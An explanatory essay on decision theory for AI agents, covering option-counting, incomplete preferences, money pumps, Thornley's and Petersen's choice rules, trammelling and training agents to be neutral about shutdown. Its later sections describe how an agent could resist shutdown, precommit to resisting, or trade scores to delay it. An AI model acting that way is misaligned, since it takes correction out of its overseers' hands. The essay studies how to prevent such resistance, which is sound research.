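The table for Ana and Ben doesn't show what is in the rooms. If Ana's second room is a broom cupboard and one of the four that Ben would lose is the only clinic in the building, an agent following the formula would still save the cupboard. Players in the door game paid to keep worthless rooms open, and an agent that counts options would do the same on people's behalf.

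The count also depends on how finely we divide the world into states. Thorstad uses this against the argument that agents will avoid shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the proof implies that most goals favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a capable agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, we can't predict much about what it will do by counting them.

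Measures of human empowerment have the same weakness. A choice among 100 identical cupboards scores 6.6 bits, while a choice between two careers scores 1. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals and the level of detail could mislead their agent, and suggest that it could gradually learn which goals a person actually has and give those more weight. This would stop the agent from overvaluing the cupboards, but it would also make the agent depend on the guesses about what people want that their method was meant to avoid.

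More options can be worse even when they all have some value, because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for this. In their model, if someone picks the option she wants 88% of the time when there are two, the best menu for her has about six options. With more, her errors would become frequent enough to outweigh the extra choice.

A different approach is to ask whether a change fits the person's own values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment partly this way. An assistant can disempower people by giving them a false picture of the world or by replacing their value judgements with its own. But someone who loses a skill because a tool now does the work is not necessarily disempowered. On this view, Ana loses nothing important if she never wanted the cupboard.

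An assistant can change what people want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system trained to satisfy people's intentions will tend to reshape those intentions, and that people may end up with fewer options without objecting. They conclude that designers should treat protecting people's ability to act as a separate goal from giving people what they say they want. A count of options can show that someone's choices are shrinking even if they seem content, but it works better as a warning than as a goal. If the count falls sharply, the agent should find out whether the person wanted that. It should ask Ana and Ben about their rooms if there is time before the door locks.

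Sometimes people want fewer options. A gambler may ask a casino to ban him, and a tenant may sign a five-year lease in return for a lower rent. An agent that counted options would treat both choices only as losses, and might stall until the landlord's offer lapsed. Heitzig and Potham's agent avoids this by committing in advance to carry out an order once the person has confirmed it. If each order or reply has a 10% chance of being a slip, and a short delay does little harm, the agent should ask for confirmation once and then obey. The tenant's agent should therefore ask while the offer is still open, and sign the lease if the tenant says yes.

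## Whether an option already lost should still affect later choices

If the tenant's agent waits too long and the landlord's offer lapses, it has to choose among the remaining flats. If it can rank any two flats, it should forget the lost one and take the best of those left. But an agent that can't rank some pairs may end up worse off by its own standards if it ignores what came before each choice.

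### The case for forgetting

The usual view in decision theory is separability, which means that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about. An agent partway through a decision tree should therefore choose as it would if the tree began at that point. The main argument is that nothing the agent does now can change what it gave up. Suppose two purchasing agents have the same preferences, beliefs and current offers, but one of them turned down a bargain last week. It is hard to see why they should now buy different things. If that agent refused a decent contract because it had missed a better one, it would lose the value of both.

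The best rules for search without recall satisfy separability. In the data-service search, an agent with three draws left should decline an offer of 0.60. If it later sees only 0.50 with one draw left, it should accept, even though it turned down a better offer earlier. Separability rules out giving weight to the loss itself, but an agent that is still learning about the market can use a lost offer as evidence that such offers exist.

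Some theorists think the past should count for more than this. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then asks for another, pointing out that their mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. If only the future counts, his argument is sound, and she could have to keep tossing indefinitely. Machina thinks she can reply that her son has already had his chance.

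A defender of separability can answer that "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat", and that the mother prefers the first. This answer works, but if we can write any lost option into the description of an outcome, separability no longer rules anything out.

The philosopher Edward McClennen went further in a 1990 book, defending what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else when it reaches a later step. Agents that can do this often get better results than agents that keep reconsidering. The difficulty is that, when the unwelcome step arrives, the agent may already have received all of the plan's benefits.

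### Options that an agent can't rank

Separability has not made the purchasing agent's choices worse so far, because the agent has measured every outcome on one scale. But people often have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. The student finds neither option better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would decide the matter, but learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war would not decide it.

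A company choosing a data service might be in a similar position if it cares about both speed and privacy. Suppose its managers agree that speed should count for between 40% and 60% of a service's score, but can't narrow the range further. The agent then prefers one service to another only if the first scores higher with speed weighted at 40% and also at 60%.

| Service | Speed | Privacy | Score if speed counts for 40% | Score if speed counts for 60% |
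|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| A | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The agent prefers A+ to A, since A+ is faster and just as private. It can't rank either of them against B.

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise cases like this. One common design gives each objective a fixed weight. With a 50% weight on speed, A+ scores 5.5 while A and B tie at 5, so the agent would choose A+ and settle a question the managers had left open. Another design lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives. That list would include A+ and B, but it wouldn't show whether they were unranked, equally good, or clearly different in value.

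### Two exchanges and a loss

Suppose the agent holds a free reservation for A+. On Monday it can exchange this for a reservation on B, but another customer will immediately take A+. On Tuesday it can exchange B for A. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, and it doesn't prefer B to A, so its preferences don't rule out either exchange. If it makes both, it ends up with A, which is slower than A+ and no better in any other way. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a trader could repeat it and take a little more from the agent each time.

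Foresight alone doesn't solve the problem. If the agent expects to toss a coin on Tuesday, Monday's exchange gives it an even chance of B or A. That chance is worth 5.0 on average at either weight, while A+ is worth 4.8 at one weight and 6.2 at the other, so the agent can't rank the exchange against keeping A+.

The loss depends on A+ being permanently gone. An agent that tosses a coin on both days ends up with A a quarter of the time. If A+ had a chance *q* of still being available on Tuesday, the chance of ending up with A would fall to (1 − *q*)/4, because the agent would never choose A while A+ was available.

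The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that a rational agent's preferences must be complete. His argument relies on separability. On Tuesday the agent is free to take A only if it ignores that it could have kept A+.

### Rules that take account of declined options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a simple solution in which an agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it turned down earlier. An agent that exchanged A+ for B on Monday would then refuse A on Tuesday and keep B.

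If the agent knows which exchanges are coming, this rule never makes it act against its preferences. Suppose the rule did make the agent keep B when it preferred A. Since A is worse than A+, B would be too, so both of Tuesday's options would be worse than A+. An agent that foresaw this would not have given up A+.

The rule works less well when chance is involved. Taken literally, it would stop the agent in the data-service search from accepting 0.50 after declining 0.60. It also fails to prevent some losses. If the agent starts with A, and can exchange A for B and then B for A+, it might keep A and miss out on A+. This wouldn't break the rule, because the agent turned down only B.

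Thornley's Caprice Rule avoids both problems by comparing whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another would leave it at least as well off on every score and better off on at least one. It may choose any of the rest. This rules out exchanging twice in the first example and keeping A in the second.

When the later trade is uncertain, the agent compares the average scores of its plans. Suppose it holds A, and someone will offer A+ for B on Tuesday with probability *q*. The agent can keep A, or exchange it for B and then trade B for A+ if the offer comes. If speed counts for 40%, the exchange plan scores better whatever *q* is. If speed counts for 60%, the exchange plan scores 4.4 + 1.8*q*, compared with 5.6 for keeping A. The agent therefore has to make the exchange if *q* is above 2/3, and may choose either plan if *q* is lower.

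*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent looks ahead at the plans still open to it and discards any that is worse than another. If several are left, it also discards any that is worse than a plan that was open to it earlier. On Tuesday, keeping B and switching to A both pass the first test, but switching to A fails the second because the agent could have kept A+ on Monday.

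| Rule | Holds A+, can exchange it for B, then B for A | Holds A, can exchange it for B, then B for A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely between unranked options at each step | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Thornley's first rule | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule | A+ or B | B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A+ or B | B or A+ |

Petersen's theorems apply both to agents that make a new plan at every step and to agents that work backwards from what they expect to do later. In either case, an agent that follows the rule never ends up with a result worse than one it knew it could have had. For agents that keep making new plans, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it. A resolute agent also avoids such results by sticking to its plan.

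These results show that incomplete preferences don't have to make an agent exploitable, but not that training would produce an agent that follows such a rule. A strict defender of separability could also object that A+ has gone by Tuesday, so the agent gains nothing *then* by refusing A. But it loses nothing either, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and the company, which cares about the result over both days, does better with an agent that follows the rule. Unlike McClennen's resolute choice, the rule lets a lost option affect a choice only when the agent has no preference between the remaining options.

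### Do the rules complete the agent's preferences?

After Monday's exchange, the agent will refuse A from Tuesday on. An observer might conclude that it prefers B to A. If every refusal adds another constraint of this kind, an agent that makes enough choices may eventually behave as though it had ranked every option. This worry is known as trammelling.

The agent doesn't have to end up that way. It could exchange A for B, exchange B back for A, and then turn down B+, a slightly more private version of B. The Caprice Rule allows all three choices because A is unranked against both B and B+. An agent with complete preferences couldn't make all three. It would make the first two only if it valued A and B equally, and it would then have to accept B+.

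Petersen argues that there is no trammelling if the agent knows what choices lie ahead, or at least how likely they are. The agent picks one plan from several acceptable ones, and not being picked doesn't make the others less acceptable. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay.

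John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that this just "frontloads all the trammelling". He argued that once the agent picks a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete, and that its actions matter more for safety than which other plans it once found acceptable. If its plan involved staying switched on, it might try to stop people from switching it off. Petersen answered that an agent with several acceptable plans doesn't mind which one it ends up with, so it has no reason to give anything up to change how likely each one is.

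Petersen seems right that making a plan doesn't change the agent's ranking. Wentworth's worry is still reasonable, because the rule for choosing plans doesn't by itself determine how hard the agent will protect the plan it chose. In the exchange, Petersen relied on further conditions in Thornley's shutdown proposal to rule out resistance, and said a formal account of an agent meeting all of them was still to come.

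Trammelling can happen when the agent meets options it hadn't thought of. Suppose the agent believed on Monday that its choice between A+ and B was final, and is then surprised by an offer of A on Tuesday. A version of Petersen's rule for such cases would make it refuse A, although A and B are unranked. Petersen proves that this effect is limited if the options fall into separate groups, with every pair ranked inside a group and no pair ranked across groups. However many choices the agent makes, the best options from the different groups stay unranked. Here the groups are {A+, A} and {B}, so the agent can always choose freely between A+ and B when both are available.

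Real purchases often don't divide so neatly into groups. A service C that scored 1 for both speed and privacy would be worse than both A and B, so it would belong with both, and the proof would no longer apply. The groups are much easier to keep separate when a designer creates them on purpose.

### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley wants to do this with shutdown times. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley had earlier proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it keeps running will try to stop people from pressing its off switch. An agent that prefers what will happen after shutdown will try to get the switch pressed. Making the agent exactly indifferent wouldn't help for long, since any small improvement to one outcome would make the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences can still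 lack a preference between the two outcomes after such an improvement.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time. If they also meet some conditions that Thornley expects of any competent agent, they will never give anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Thornley calls this property neutrality. In one example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips can either allow shutdown or use some resources to resist it.

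| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that shutdown comes late | 10% | 90% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each possible shutdown time. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in either case, so it allows shutdown.

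An agent with incomplete preferences could follow the rules above to prevent avoidable losses. Otherwise, training for competence might remove those preferences, and neutrality with them. Thornley also argues that a competent agent in the real world never gives any shutdown time a probability of exactly zero. Every action then leaves some chance of early shutdown and some chance of late shutdown, and under the paper's further conditions the agent can rank all such actions. Choices between options it can't rank occur mainly in training. This should reduce the risk of trammelling, because the agent would seldom face a choice that a lost option could settle.

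#### Plans made before the news

A related problem remains when a neutral agent is about to learn whether it can expect a profitable period. Before it finds out, it may want to commit itself to resisting shutdown if the news is good. In Thornley's example, this commitment raises the agent's average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 when shutdown comes late and makes no difference when it comes early. Once the news is in, resisting would only make the agent worse off, so it no longer wants to.

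Thornley expects this to cause little trouble, because the agent would have to spend resources to bind itself, for example by building a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. But an agent that was resolute in McClennen's sense would carry out its earlier plan without the robot. So if designers want a neutral agent to accept shutdown, they should probably let lost options break ties but not train the agent to stick to old plans regardless of what it now prefers.

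#### Results from training

Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this kind of training on simple agents in gridworlds, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). The training reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a choice of shutdown time within a series of attempts. The agent can't tell the attempts apart, so it does best by choosing randomly between shutdown times and then working as well as it can in the time it has.

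Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, applied the method to four fairly small language models. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same shutdown time and 1 means choosing evenly between two. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on new tasks, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary training. They still nearly always chose the better piece of work for whichever shutdown time they had picked.

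In a harder test, the models could influence shutdown by accepting lower scores. In one prompt, a model could raise the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75% by accepting a score two points lower no matter when shutdown came. This would raise its average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so ordinary training favours the trade even though it violates neutrality. The models made such trades less often after the new training than after ordinary training, by 5 to 20 percentage points. The difference was 17 to 27 percentage points when the models had little to gain.

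This is encouraging, especially as the models had never trained on choices that involved chance. However, they answered separate written questions, and trammelling would show up only over a series of choices in which earlier refusals could affect later ones. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recordings of agents at work into tests of whether they halt when told to, which could make longer tasks easier to study.

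#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In a gridworld where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra time would bring. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax-dodger who argues that he will be better off not having paid whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

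Thornley accepts a version of this drawback. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing cuts its chance of continuing from 99% to 1%. A neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it $1 better off no matter when it is shut down. It won't give up $1 to keep open the option of future work. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, whereas they might never get the chance with an agent that resisted shutdown.

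In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead suggest giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no amount of useful work could justify disobeying it. The agent would not have to be neutral about when it is shut down, but it would have to learn this priority, which they say is hard to do from examples of people's preferences.

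They still think agents need to handle incomplete preferences, because the people they help have them. A manager choosing between A and B may pick A one day and B the next. An agent that assumes she can rank all her options will treat this as a mistake, and, as in the off-switch game, it has less reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. The agent should therefore let her answer that neither is better.

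### Looking ahead before declining

An agent that uses one of these rules has a reason to be careful about what it turns down, even if it doesn't dislike risk, because each refusal can narrow what it may choose later. Once the purchasing agent has given up A+ for B, it can't switch to A or to any other service that is worse than A+, unless it comes to prefer that service to B. If it had given up A for B, it could still accept A+. Turning down the best offer of its kind therefore rules out more than turning down a mediocre one, and the agent should find out what else is likely to come up before it refuses the best one.

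The agent should also ask the managers about their priorities before the first exchange. If they decide on Monday that speed counts for 60%, the agent keeps A+, which scores 6.2. If they decide this on Tuesday, after the agent has switched to B, its best remaining option is A, which scores 5.6. It should take A even though it once turned down something better, because A now ranks above B and the agent doesn't need the lost option to break a tie. Applying Thornley's first rule literally would leave the company with B, which scores 4.4, because of a service it can no longer have.
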